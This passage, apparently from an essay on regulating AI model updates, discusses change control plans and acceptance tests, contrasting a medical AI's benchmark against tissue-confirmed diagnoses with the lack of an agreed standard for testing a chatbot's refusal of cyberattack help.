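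That is why a change control plan depends so heavily on its acceptance test for each new version. Certifying a region of weights could replace some of this testing, but so far only for small models or the last layers of larger ones. Fibresolve's developers could compare its answers with diagnoses that surgical tissue samples supported in 94.7% of cases. Someone updating a chatbot has no comparable standard for "refuses to help with cyberattacks", and would have to agree on one with the regulator before such a plan could work.
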